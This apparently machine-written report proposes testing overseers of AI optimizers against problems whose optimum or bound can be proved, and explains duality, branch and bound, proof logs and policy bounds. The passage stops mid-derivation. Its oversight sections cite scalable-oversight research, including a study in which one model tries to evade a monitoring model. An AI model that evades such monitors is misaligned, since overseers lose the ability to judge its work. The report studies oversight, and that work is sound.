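# Using problems with certifiable optima to calibrate oversight of optimizing AI systems

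## Optimizing systems, overseers and certified optima

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best choice among those that a set of rules permits. Companies use it to route trucks and schedule staff, and they increasingly hand such work to AI systems. An overseer, which may be a person or another AI model, must then judge the result, but often cannot tell how much better it could have been. For some problems, though, mathematicians can prove the value of the best possible answer, or prove a limit that no answer can beat. Such proofs make it possible to test the overseer by asking for a judgment without showing the proof, then comparing that judgment with what was proved.

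### Optimization problems

Every optimization problem has choices to make, constraints on those choices, and an objective, which is a number to minimize (such as a cost) or maximize (such as a profit). The standard example is the traveling salesman problem, in which a salesman must visit every city on a list and return home in the least time. The choice is the order of the cities, the constraint is that he visits each city exactly once, and the objective is the total travel time. An instance is a problem with specific data filled in, in this case a particular list of cities and the travel time between each pair.

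A solution is feasible if it breaks none of the constraints. It is optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible solution has a better objective value. Any order of the cities makes a feasible tour, but in most business problems finding a feasible solution takes work. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 200 such problems to answer directly, without optimization software. In one group of 20, the models had to decide which facilities to open and which customers each would serve, at the lowest total cost. A plan had to meet every customer's demand, stay within each facility's capacity and follow rules such as "if facility A opens, B must open too". One model, GPT-5.2-pro, returned a feasible plan for all 20 instances, but none of the six models' plans for these instances came within 0.1% of the optimum. Stronger models have come out since, but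 the result shows that feasibility implies little about quality.

A tour is a single, fixed solution, but other problems call for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation that can arise. For example, a shop that reorders stock each evening without knowing the next day's sales needs a policy because the right order depends on how much stock is left. The objective is then an average, such as the cost per day over years of trading, and one good week may be due more to luck than to the policy. Finding a tour's length only requires adding up its legs, but finding a policy's average cost takes a calculation or a long simulation. Determining whether a better policy exists takes further work.

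### Finding a good answer and proving it the best

A certified optimum is the best achievable value together with a proof that nothing better exists. A team at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere found one for a walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* gives the shortest walking time as 15,386,177 seconds, a little over 178 days, with a proof that no other order of stops is faster. The number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, which is far too many to check one by one. The proof instead relies on an easier version of the problem, in which the walker may, for instance, send half of himself down each branch of a fork. No real tour can be shorter than the best solution to this easier version.

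According to the University of Waterloo, the largest solved instance of the traveling salesman problem grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 points half a century later. The Korean tour is the largest solved on a road map.

These successes are consistent with the traveling salesman problem being NP-hard, because NP-hardness concerns solving every instance and doesn't rule out solving a particular one, such as the Korean bars. As Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman* explains, a method that quickly solved every instance would also quickly solve every problem whose answers are easy to verify, and most mathematicians expect that no such method exists. Nobody had proved this by late November 2026, although the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thought a proof was close.

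The same limit applies to AI systems. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a "superhuman" system is unlikely to solve the worst instances of NP-hard problems, and that a system which seems to do so has probably learned something about the kind of instances that arise in practice. If that is right, a very strong AI optimizer will often still be a heuristic, a method that finds good solutions without proving how good they are. Oversight is difficult when the AI can't also supply a proof, because otherwise the overseer only needs to check the proof.

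The Korean computation shows how much the two tasks can differ. On 10 December 2024 the Waterloo team sent the table of walking times to Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University, whose program LKH is the leading heuristic for tours. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, he had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour and one of 15,386,177 seconds the next day. The second tour was optimal, but the team needed another two months to prove it, and the whole project took about 44 years of processor time spread over many machines. Anyone shown both tours could have seen that the second was 13,813 seconds shorter, but could not have told from the tours alone that the first was already within 0.09% of the best possible or that the second could not be improved.

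Before the proof arrived, the team was confident that the tour was at least very close to optimal, and they were right. Three independent runs of the heuristic had ended at the same length, and a month earlier Helsgaun's tour for a similar Japanese instance had turned out to be optimal. The team was making the kind of estimate an overseer makes, but with two advantages that most overseers lack. They were some of the most experienced people in the field, and they had a recent case of the same kind to go on.

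### Better than before, or close to the best

Suppose a delivery firm's old route is 120 km long and an AI system proposes one of 108 km. The firm can check the new route on a map and confirm that it is 10% shorter. If the shortest possible route is 107 km, the new one is less than 1% above the optimum and further effort would be wasted. If the shortest possible route is 80 km, the new one is 35% above the optimum and the firm will burn unnecessary fuel every day. The improvement over the old route is 12 km in both cases, so it doesn't show how close the new route is to the optimum. That closeness is measured against the shortest possible route, which nobody may ever have seen.

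The maintainers of CVRPLib, an online library of truck-routing instances, list improved solutions from anyone after checking them. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) records five such improvements under 25 November alone. When someone claims that a solution is optimal, the maintainers also require a citable reference for the method.

Experts can be wrong for decades about how much room for improvement remains, as two recent results on the limits of algorithms show. The first concerns how the number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers (matrices) grows with their size *n*. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how researchers brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization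 and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a further improvement, made with the help of an AI coding agent from Google DeepMind. Each record was plainly better than the last, but how much room remained was a matter of opinion, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in that figure, which he doubted. In October an OpenAI system brought the exponent down to 9/4, or 2.25, and in November it proved that no method can go lower. Anyone who believed in 2024 that the limit was 2 was therefore overestimating the remaining room about threefold.

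A new record for computing the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, turned out to be much further from the limit than the small improvement suggested. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about *N* log *N* steps for *N* numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to slightly below 1. Aaronson reports that in November OpenAI proved that the best possible power is one half, with a matching lower bound. These two cases show that recognizing a record and judging how much improvement remains are different skills, though both cases concern general methods rather than single instances, and the evidence for what experts believed is largely anecdotal.

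### The oversight problem

AI safety researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The overseer of an optimizing system can usually check by arithmetic that a solution is feasible and better than the previous one, but the solution's distance from the optimum is harder to check. Tso and colleagues write that there are too many possible combinations for people to verify a solution by inspection. They assumed this and tested only models, so their work does not show how well a person could estimate a solution's quality without verifying it.

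The estimate probably gets harder as the optimizer improves. An overseer who can solve the problem tolerably well can compare the AI's route with their own best attempt, and if the AI's route is worse, something is wrong. Once the AI's routes are always better, this comparison gives the same result whether they are nearly optimal or far from it. A run of ever smaller improvements does not help much either, because it can mean that the heuristic has reached the optimum or that it has got stuck. There is similar evidence from other tasks. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games between a monitoring model and a model trying to evade it, and estimated that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in capability widens.

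### The proposal

The proposal is to measure this kind of misjudgment on problems where the truth is available. Researchers choose instances for which they can prove the optimum, or at least a bound on it, and have an AI system solve them. They show the overseer each instance and the AI's solution but hide the certificate, the checkable evidence that the optimum or bound is correct. The overseer estimates how far the solution is from the optimum, for example "about 5% too long", and the researchers compare that estimate with the certified optimum or bound. Over many instances, they can work out whether the overseer tends to be too generous or too harsh, by how much, and whether the errors grow as the AI system gets stronger.

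A bound on the optimum is often enough to check an overseer's judgment. Nobody knows the shortest tour of the 1,904,711 cities in the largest of the well-known tour instances, but the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists a lower bound showing that Helsgaun's best tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. An overseer who judged that tour to be 5% too long would therefore be provably wrong.

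The proposal borrows its shape from sandwiching, an experiment in which a less capable overseer supervises a more capable model and is then scored against a better source of truth. In the version that Bowman and colleagues set out, the better source is a group of human experts, who may give no help during the experiment and come in only at the end to grade it. (In operations research, the applied study of decisions such as routing and scheduling, people also speak of a bound and a solution "sandwiching" the unknown optimum between them. The two uses of the word are unrelated.)

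Human experts can grade a model only while they are better at the task than it is, so the original design stops working just where the worry about oversight begins. Replacing the experts with a certificate removes this limit. The bound on the Korean tour would be equally valid if the tour came from a system that no human could match. However, the experiment is then restricted to problems with an exact objective and a provable bound, and it is open to dispute whether an overseer's errors on these problems are evidence about its errors elsewhere.

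### Separate literatures

No published study seems to have combined a hidden certificate, a strong AI optimizer and an assisted overseer in one design. Several recent papers include one or two of these elements, but the evidence has to come from fields that mostly do not cite one another.

*From Intents to Algorithms* (2026) comes close to this kind of calibration, but nobody in the study has to estimate how far a solution is from the optimum. It scores algorithms that a language model discovered for transport networks against certified optima, and makes no claim about distance from the optimum for instances where the solver stops without a proof. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) compares chess players' moves with known correct play, but the players are making their own decisions, not judging an AI's.

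In two other papers, language models acting as judges were better at ranking options than at scoring them. In *GRIMIP* (2026), a language model proposes settings for optimization software and predicts how well each will perform. A check of 2,019 proposals across 100 instances found that its rankings were useful for choosing among settings, but its predicted numbers were poorly calibrated. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model judge with a human rater on 20 pairs of programs, each with a rough version and a refined one. The two largely agreed on the ranking, with a correlation of 0.77, but the model reported a difference in quality 2.8 times as large as the human did. Because there was only one human rater and no independent measure of quality, the paper could show that at least one of the two judges was wrong about the rough versions, but not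 which.

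## How a bound proves the quality of a single solution

The proof for the Korean tour relied on a relaxation, which is an easier version of the problem with some of the rules dropped. Most bounds come from relaxations. Every solution that obeys all the original rules also obeys the ones that remain. If the goal is to minimize some quantity, the relaxation's minimum is therefore no greater than the original problem's minimum, which makes it a lower bound.

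### The five-sided ring

A ring has five corners, numbered 1 to 5, and five edges, each joining one corner to the next. The task is to choose as few corners as possible so that every edge touches at least one of them. A security firm faces a similar problem when it places cameras at junctions to watch every corridor of a building. Mathematicians call this problem vertex cover, and it is NP-hard for networks in general.

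Corners 1, 3 and 4 together touch all five edges. Each corner touches only two edges, so two corners can touch at most four, and the optimum is 3. Counting is enough for a network this small, but larger networks need a method that doesn't depend on spotting an argument like this.

Let *x*₁ be 1 if corner 1 belongs to the chosen set and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other corners. The objective is to minimize *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅, and each edge contributes one constraint:

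*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 1, *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 1, *x*₃ + *x*₄ ≥ 1, *x*₄ + *x*₅ ≥ 1, *x*₅ + *x*₁ ≥ 1

The problem is hard because every *x* must be a whole number. Without that rule, it becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with very many variables. The best solution of this relaxation gives every corner the value ½. The two ends of each edge then add up to ½ + ½ = 1, which is just enough, and the total over all corners is 2.5.

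Multiplying each of the five constraints by ½ and adding them up proves that no fractional solution has a lower total. Every corner lies on two edges, so its variable appears twice with a factor of ½, and the sum is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ ≥ 2.5. The certificate is the set of five multipliers, a weight of ½ on each edge. Anyone can check it with a few additions, without knowing where the weights came from.

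Other weights also give valid bounds, as long as none is negative and the two weights that meet at each corner add up to at most 1. Finding the weights with the highest total is itself a linear program, called the dual of the original (the primal). UC Riverside's lecture notes *Example* give this pair of programs for networks of any shape in which each corner has its own cost. The weights meeting at a corner may then add up to at most that corner's cost.

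Weak duality is the rule that a permitted dual solution never has a higher total than a permitted primal one. For vertex cover the proof takes one line. Write *y*ₑ for the weight on edge *e*, and *u* and *v* for the corners at its ends:

Σₑ *y*ₑ ≤ Σₑ *y*ₑ(*x*ᵤ + *x*ᵥ) = Σᵥ *x*ᵥ · (sum of the weights meeting at *v*) ≤ Σᵥ *x*ᵥ

The first step holds because *x*ᵤ + *x*ᵥ is at least 1 on every edge. The middle step collects the same terms by corner instead of by edge, and the last holds because the weights at a corner add up to at most 1. The same argument works for any linear program. If the primal minimizes *c*·*x* subject to *Ax* ≥ *b* and *x* ≥ 0, the dual maximizes *b*·*y* subject to *A*ᵀ*y* ≤ *c* and *y* ≥ 0, and

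*b*·*y* ≤ (*Ax*)·*y* = *x*·(*A*ᵀ*y*) ≤ *c*·*x*

Whole-number solutions are among the permitted values of *x*, so the bound applies to them too. Whenever a linear program has an optimum, some set of multipliers proves it exactly, as with the 2.5 here.

Suppose an AI system returns four corners. Measured against the bound of 2.5, the certified gap is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 60%. Measured against the optimum of 3, the true gap is (4 − 3) / 3, or 33%. In this example, rounding up the bound removes the difference. The number of chosen corners must be a whole number, so the bound of 2.5 can be raised to 3, which makes the certified gap 33% as well.

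### A large gap can come from a weak bound

The integrality gap is the ratio between the best whole-number value and the best value of the relaxation. (Many authors use the term only for the worst ratio over all instances of a problem.) For the ring it is 3 / 2.5, or 1.2, but it can be much larger. In a network of 100 corners with an edge between every pair, leaving out any two corners would leave the edge between them uncovered, so the optimum is 99. Giving each corner the value ½ satisfies every constraint of the relaxation, and the bound is only 50. An AI system that found an optimal solution to this instance would therefore have a certified gap of 98%. Rounding the bound up does not help because 50 is already a whole number.

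A certified gap combines two shortfalls, the solution's distance above the optimum and the bound's distance below it, and they can't be separated using the gap alone. A method from the same UC Riverside notes, which produces a cover and a bound together, illustrates this on the ring. The method raises the weights on the edges until none can go any higher, then chooses every corner that has reached its limit. On the ring it may put a weight of 1 on the edge between corners 1 and 2 and on the edge between 3 and 4. It then returns those four corners with a bound of 2, which gives a certified gap of 100%. The same four corners had a gap of 60% with the weights of ½ and 33% with rounding.

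The method guarantees that the number of chosen corners is never more than twice the bound, because the weights at each chosen corner add up to 1 and each edge has only two ends. An overseer could rely on this guarantee for any network, but it is loose and would be the same for a good cover as for a rather wasteful one.

Tighter bounds come from adding constraints, called cutting planes or cuts, that every whole-number solution satisfies but some fractional ones do not. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto give the example of three corners all joined to each other. Any real cover includes at least two of them, so the constraint *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ + *x*ₖ ≥ 2 excludes no real cover, but it rules out giving each of the three the value ½. For the five-sided ring, the corresponding cut requires a total of at least 3.

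### Branch and bound

On hard instances, cuts usually leave a gap between the bound and the best known solution. Solvers then divide the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. In the ring, the relaxation gives corner 1 the value ½, but in a real solution it must be either in or out. If corner 1 is out, corners 2 and 5 must both be in to cover the edges they share with it, and the edge between 3 and 4 needs one more corner, for a total of at least 3. If corner 1 is in, the edge between 2 and 3 and the edge between 4 and 5 still need covering. These edges have no corner in common, so they need one each, and the total is again at least 3. Every solution falls under one of these cases, so 3 is a lower bound for the whole problem.

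A solver does the same on a larger scale:

1. It solves the relaxation of the whole problem. If the answer happens to consist of whole numbers, it is optimal and the work is done.
2. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, such as 2.4, and creates one subproblem in which the variable is at most 2 and another in which it is at least 3.
3. It solves the relaxation of each subproblem. It discards a subproblem that has no solution, or whose bound is no better than the best complete solution found so far, which specialists call the incumbent.
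4. It splits the remaining subproblems in the same way. At any moment the lowest bound among the open subproblems is a bound on the whole problem, unless the incumbent is already lower. When no subproblem is left open, the incumbent is optimal.

The number of subproblems can double with every level of splitting, so a run may take far too long to finish. Stopping it early still leaves an incumbent and a valid bound, which together give a certified gap. The incumbent may well be closer to optimal than that gap suggests. *What is the MIPGap*, from the maker of the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, explains that a run sometimes finds the optimal solution early, while the gap is still 40%, for example. The solver spends the rest of the run raising the bound, which improves the proof and shrinks the gap to zero without changing the solution.

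### The Held-Karp bound for tours

Dropping a rule outright often gives a weak bound. Lagrangian relaxation replaces the rule with penalties in the objective for breaking it, then adjusts the penalties to make the bound as high as possible. Michael Held and Richard Karp developed this idea for the traveling salesman problem. In 1971 they solved a 64-city instance, which the University of Waterloo lists as the first advance on the 49-city record of 1954.

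In a tour, every city has exactly two links. Held and Karp's relaxation drops that rule but keeps the network connected. It sets one city aside, joins all the others in a tree (a connected network with no loops), and then links the city set aside to two of them. The result is called a 1-tree. Every tour is a 1-tree, because removing one city from a tour leaves a path, and a path is a tree. The shortest 1-tree is therefore no longer than the shortest tour. It is also easy to find by adding the shortest links between the other cities one after another, skipping any that would close a loop, and then adding the two shortest links from the city set aside.

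Suppose a depot lies one minute from each of four villages, and any two villages are two minutes apart. The best tour takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 minutes. To build a 1-tree, we set one village aside and connect the depot to the other three, which takes 3 minutes. We then link the remaining village to the depot and to one other village, which adds 3 more. The bound is therefore 6 minutes, so even the optimal tour has a certified gap of 33%. The bound is low because the 1-tree uses all four one-minute links to the depot, while a tour can use only two.

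Now we add one minute to every link at the depot. Every tour uses exactly two of these links, so every tour becomes two minutes longer and the best tour remains the best. All links now take two minutes, and a 1-tree on five places always has five links, so the shortest 1-tree takes 10 minutes. Subtracting the two minutes added to every tour gives a bound of 8 minutes, which proves that the 8-minute tour is optimal.

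In general, let *c*ᵤᵥ be the distance between cities *u* and *v*, and give each city a charge π, which may be negative. The bound is

(length of the shortest 1-tree when each link costs *c*ᵤᵥ + πᵤ + πᵥ) − 2 Σᵥ πᵥ

The bound is valid whatever the charges are, so choosing them badly can only weaken it. A program raises the charge at cities with more than two links, lowers it at cities with only one, and repeats. The highest bound that any charges can produce is the Held-Karp bound. It can still be lower than the length of the shortest tour, in which case branch and bound has to close the gap. Similar charges also help to bound the value of a policy.

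### How solvers and benchmarks report gaps

A gap of "40%" is ambiguous unless the denominator is stated. This report's certified gap divides by the bound, while Gurobi divides by the solution's value. According to the documentation in GAMS's *SCIP*, the open-source solver SCIP divides by whichever of the two is smaller, with an option to divide by the solution's value instead. The smaller number is the bound for a positive cost, but the solution's value for a positive reward, because the bound then lies above the solution. Tso and colleagues, whose test of six language models appears above, divide by the proven optimum.

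Some studies do not use a bound at all and compare with a reference solution. One is *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written optimization programs, which divides by the value of the solution that Gurobi found. The four corners on the ring can therefore have any of these gaps:

| Compared with | Divided by | Gap of the four-corner solution |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation bound of 2.5 | Bound (SCIP) | 60% |
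| Relaxation bound of 2.5 | Solution (Gurobi) | 37.5% |
| Rounded bound of 3 | Bound | 33% |
| Proven optimum of 3 | Optimum (Tso and colleagues) | 33% |
| Reference solution that also has 4 corners | Reference (*FrontierOR*) | 0% |

In a minimization problem, a gap *g* measured as a fraction of the bound becomes *g* / (1 + *g*) as a fraction of the solution's value. This hardly changes small gaps (1% becomes 0.99%), but if the solution's value is ten times the bound, the gap is 900% of the bound and only 90% of the solution's value.

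The word "optimal" in a solver's report also allows for some error. According to Gurobi's *MIPGap*, the solver stops "with an optimal result" once the gap is below a tolerance, which is 0.01% by default. Gurobi doesn't set the tolerance to zero because computers calculate with limited precision and closing the last fraction of a percent can take disproportionately long. Tso and colleagues used a looser tolerance, counting a language model's answer as optimal if it came within 0.1% of the proven value. These tolerances matter little for checking an overseer who is wrong by several percentage points, but they would matter in a test of whether the overseer can tell an optimal solution from a nearly optimal one.

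Time limits have a larger effect. *FrontierOR* contains 180 tasks from published operations research, with five large instances of each, and Gurobi had one hour on one processor core to solve each instance. It did not prove optimality within the hour on 471 of the 900 instances, and the median gap between solution and bound on these was 24.3%. If the objective is a positive cost, a solution with that gap, in Gurobi's convention, can be up to 32% above the optimum. An AI program that matches such a reference solution has a gap of zero to the reference, even though its solution may also be up to 32% above the optimum. The program may also beat the reference and get a negative gap, which could never happen against a true optimum. A negative gap proves that the reference was not optimal, but doesn't show how much further the program's solution could be improved.

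Tso and colleagues avoided the problem by discarding every task on which Gurobi did not finish its proof in time. All their gaps are therefore true gaps, but the remaining tasks are those an ordinary solver can manage, and the results may not hold for harder ones. *From Intents to Algorithms*, the study of transport networks, recommends keeping the unsolved instances and reporting them separately, each with its best known solution and bound. That seems better for testing an overseer of strong optimizers, because oversight is often hardest on the instances without a finished proof.

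### Why optimality may have no short proof

A tour proves that a tour of its length exists, but it cannot prove that no shorter tour exists. Complexity theorists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. "Short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size.

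The question "Is there a tour shorter than 100 km?" belongs to NP. If it also belonged to coNP, so would every other question in NP, because the traveling salesman problem is one of the hardest in that class, and NP and coNP would be the same. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Linear programs belong to both classes because of duality. A primal solution proves that a value is achievable, and a set of multipliers proves that no better value is. Requiring the variables to be whole numbers removes this guarantee, and *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) points out that small certificates of optimality may not exist for such problems.

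This is a statement about the worst case, but particular instances, such as the ring, can have very short proofs. In 1954, George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson proved that their 49-city tour was optimal, using a linear relaxation and dual weights that gave a bound equal to the tour's length. They printed the tour in one figure and the proof in the next, and a reader could check both by hand.

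### The certificate for 85,900 cities

Nobody could check the 85,900-city record in that way, and repeating the computation was hardly practical because it took more than 136 years of processor time. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, therefore published a file of evidence and a program to check it. The program has 6,646 lines of code and does not contain a solver for linear programs, so a careful reader can inspect all of it. The 32.2-megabyte file holds the tour, the branch-and-bound tree, the cuts, and a set of dual weights for every leaf (final case) of the tree.

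The tour's length is 142,382,641, and Helsgaun's program LKH was the first to find one of that length. The relaxation of the whole problem, with 18,312 cuts added, gives a lower bound of about 142,381,678.2. The gap between the tour's length and this bound is less than 0.0007%, well within Gurobi's default tolerance for accepting a solution as optimal. Nearly all the branching was used to close this gap.

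To verify the proof, the program first checks that every cut holds for all tours, since a single false cut could push the bound too high. Of the 18,312 cuts, 17,135 match known types. Each of the rest reduces to a much smaller traveling salesman problem. Five of these come with stored proofs, 346 are copies of others under different numbering, and the program solves the remaining 826 with Held and Karp's branch and bound. It then uses the dual weights to compute a bound for each leaf and confirms that every bound is above 142,382,640. Distances in this instance are whole numbers, so no tour can be shorter than 142,382,641. The same rounding step turned 2.5 into 3 on the ring.

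The linear-programming software that produced the dual weights works with limited precision, so rounding errors may make the weights violate a dual constraint by a tiny amount. The dual has spare variables that can absorb any such violation, which slightly lowers the bound. The checking program makes this correction in exact arithmetic, so the bound is correct even if the weights are slightly wrong.

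The whole check took about 569 hours on one processor, with 568.5 of those hours spent on the 826 small tour problems. Computing the bounds at the leaves took 70 seconds. Applegate and colleagues could have shortened the check by storing more proofs for the small problems, but the file would have been much larger.

### Proof logs for integer programs

The tour certificate relies on facts about tours, so it does not apply to scheduling or facility location. For those problems, researchers use VIPR, a general format that Cheung and colleagues introduced. It covers mixed-integer linear programs, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some or all variables must be whole numbers. The solver records its proof as a list of statements, and a separate program checks them in order.

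Independent checks are worthwhile because solvers do occasionally return wrong results, through rounding errors or programming mistakes. A modern solver has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) argues that a formal guarantee for all of it is unrealistic. It is more practical to certify each answer separately. The format permits only a few kinds of step: adding up constraints with multipliers, rounding, and splitting into cases. On the ring, a log of the branching proof could look like this, with "total" standing for the sum of all five variables:

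| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1 to C5 | The five edge constraints, in the order given above | Given |
| A1 | *x*₁ ≤ 0 | Assumption |
| D1 | total ≥ 3 | C1 + C3 + C5 − A1 |
| A2 | *x*₁ ≥ 1 | Assumption |
| D2 | total ≥ 3 | C2 + C4 + A2 |
| D3 | total ≥ 3 | D1 and D2, since A1 or A2 must hold |

The last line no longer depends on either assumption. A log that used rounding would need only two derived lines, one adding the five constraints, each multiplied by ½, to get 2.5, and one rounding that up to 3.

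Cheung and colleagues tested the format on 107 instances with a version of SCIP that calculates without rounding errors. It solved 39 instances in their easier group both with and without logging, taking an average of 48 seconds with a log and 23 without. Checking the log took 11.5 seconds. Logs can be large, but much of their content is often unnecessary. One shrank from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes after a program removed every line that the final result did not depend on. In that run the bound had been exact from the start, and the solver had spent the long search only looking for a solution to match it. The checker can also confirm the bound and solution in the log of a run that stopped early, so a certified gap on an unsolved instance can be as trustworthy as a certified optimum.

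The standard release of SCIP now includes proof logging. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, describe an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs that can write such a log. Users can check the log with an ordinary program or with a formally verified one, meaning that a computer has checked a proof of the program's correctness. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver* (2024) showed how to express two more of the solver's shortcuts in the permitted steps, and *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) formally defined when a log is valid.

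The proof still has a gap because the log starts only after the solver has simplified the problem by removing redundant variables and constraints. The checker can confirm that the final solution is feasible for the original problem, but the bound is certified only for the simplified one. A separate method can certify the simplification for problems with only yes-or-no variables and whole-number data. Exact solving is also slow. Hojny and colleagues tested ordinary and exact versions of SCIP with a two-hour limit. Of the 350 runs that at least one version finished, the ordinary version finished 342 and the exact version 161. The exact version took about ten times as long on average.

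An ordinary solver is probably good enough for most instances in a test of overseers, because its errors are rare and usually tiny compared with errors of human judgment. A proof log becomes important when an AI system returns a solution that seems to beat the bound. Either the solution breaks a constraint or the bound is wrong, and researchers need to know which before they can score anyone's estimate.

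## How a bound proves the quality of a policy

A policy's value is an average over possible futures, so a single good result can be misleading. Suppose a seller can take 6 for a machine today or wait until tomorrow, when another buyer will offer either 10 or 0, each with probability one half. Waiting is worth 5 on average, so the optimal policy is to sell today for 6. But if the seller waits, she has an even chance of earning 10, and waiting would then look like a good decision to an overseer who saw only that result.

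Realistic problems have too many possible futures to list, so analysts estimate a policy's value by simulation. They draw many scenarios (complete courses of events) at random, run the policy through each one, and average the results. Brown and Smith (2022) explain in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* that this works even for very complex systems, but it doesn't usually reveal the best policy or a limit on its value. Researchers can compute the best policy's value exactly for small instances and for some games, but they need a bound for other problems.

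These values all depend on the probabilities in the model. If the chance of an offer of 10 were 70%, waiting would be worth 7 and would be the better policy. An overseer in a calibration test therefore needs to know the probabilities as well as the rules. Otherwise, a wrong estimate of the gap may only reflect different expectations about the buyers.

### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming starts at the last decision and works backward. Suppose the seller can also turn down tomorrow's offer and wait for a third buyer, who comes a day later with the same odds. On the last day she accepts any offer, so reaching that day is worth 5. Tomorrow she would accept an offer of 10 but refuse an offer of 0 and wait, so tomorrow is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. That is more than today's offer of 6, so she should now wait.

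The general rule is the Bellman equation. A state is everything about the current situation that matters for the future, such as the day and the offer on the table. If *V*ₜ(*s*) is the most that any policy can earn on average from state *s* at time *t*, then

*V*ₜ(*s*) = max over actions *a* of E[reward now + *V*ₜ₊₁(next state)]

where E stands for the average over chance events. Filling in this table from the last period to the first produces the optimal policy along with its value. The table is also a certificate, since anyone can check the equation at each state without trusting the program that filled it in.

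The number of states limits the method. Brown and Smith describe an investor who holds cash and several risky assets and pays a fee on every trade. If we divide each holding into 100 levels and the state of the market into 20, a problem with three risky assets has 2 billion states. With ten risky assets, there are 10²² states even if we ignore the state of the market.

### Solved games

The same backward pass can solve a game, where it is called retrograde analysis. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player who faces an empty pile has lost. A player who faces one or two stones can take them all and win. With three stones, every move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. The pattern repeats, so the optimal policy is to leave the opponent a multiple of three whenever possible.

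To solve chess endgames, a program lists every arrangement of a few pieces and marks the checkmates. It then works backward, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When no more marks can be added, the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program must solve those first. The result is called a tablebase. Public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

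Many tablebases also record how many moves remain until checkmate, which makes them easy to check one position at a time. A won position must have a move to a lost position with a lower count, and every move from a lost position must lead to a won position with a lower count. A drawn position must have no winning move and, unless it is stalemate, at least one move that keeps the draw.

A tablebase can grade every move a player makes in the positions it covers. A move that turns a win into a draw is a mistake, even if it looked sensible. But the only grades are win, draw and loss, so a tablebase is better for testing whether an overseer notices errors than whether they can tell a 2% gap from a 10% gap. Larger games need a different approach. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta combined endgame tablebases with a search forward from the opening to prove that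 checkers is a draw under perfect play. Their proof settles the starting position but not every position that players might reach.

### Foresight and its price

When a problem is too hard to solve exactly, a relaxation can provide a bound, as it does for tours. *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) presents a general way to derive such bounds, building on earlier work on pricing stock options. The method drops the rule that a decision may depend only on what the decision-maker knows at the time.

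In the original example, with only one later buyer, a seller who could see the future would wait if the later buyer was going to offer 10 and sell today for 6 if he was going to offer 0. She would earn (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 on average. No ordinary seller can do better, because a seller with foresight could always ignore what she knows and copy the ordinary seller's policy. The policy "wait" earns 5 on average, so it falls short of the optimum by at most 3.

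The bound of 8 is loose because foresight is so valuable here. Brown and colleagues therefore charge a penalty for using it. If the seller waits, she pays the offer minus its mean of 5, so she pays 5 when the offer is 10 and receives 5 (a penalty of −5) when it is 0. If she sells today, she pays no penalty.

| Tomorrow's offer | Sell today | Wait | Wait, after penalty | Best choice with foresight | Best choice with foresight, after penalty |
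|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

With the penalty, foresight no longer helps, and the bound falls to 6. "Wait" is therefore at most 1 below the optimum. Selling today earns 6, so the shortfall is exactly 1. As a percentage of the bound, the certified gap drops from 37.5% to about 17%, although the policy has not changed.

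The penalty is fair to an ordinary seller because she has to decide before she sees the offer. If she waits, she is as likely to pay 5 as to receive 5, so the penalty costs her nothing on average. Write ω for a scenario, *r* for the total reward, π for the total penalty and *a* for a sequence of actions. For every policy α without foresight,

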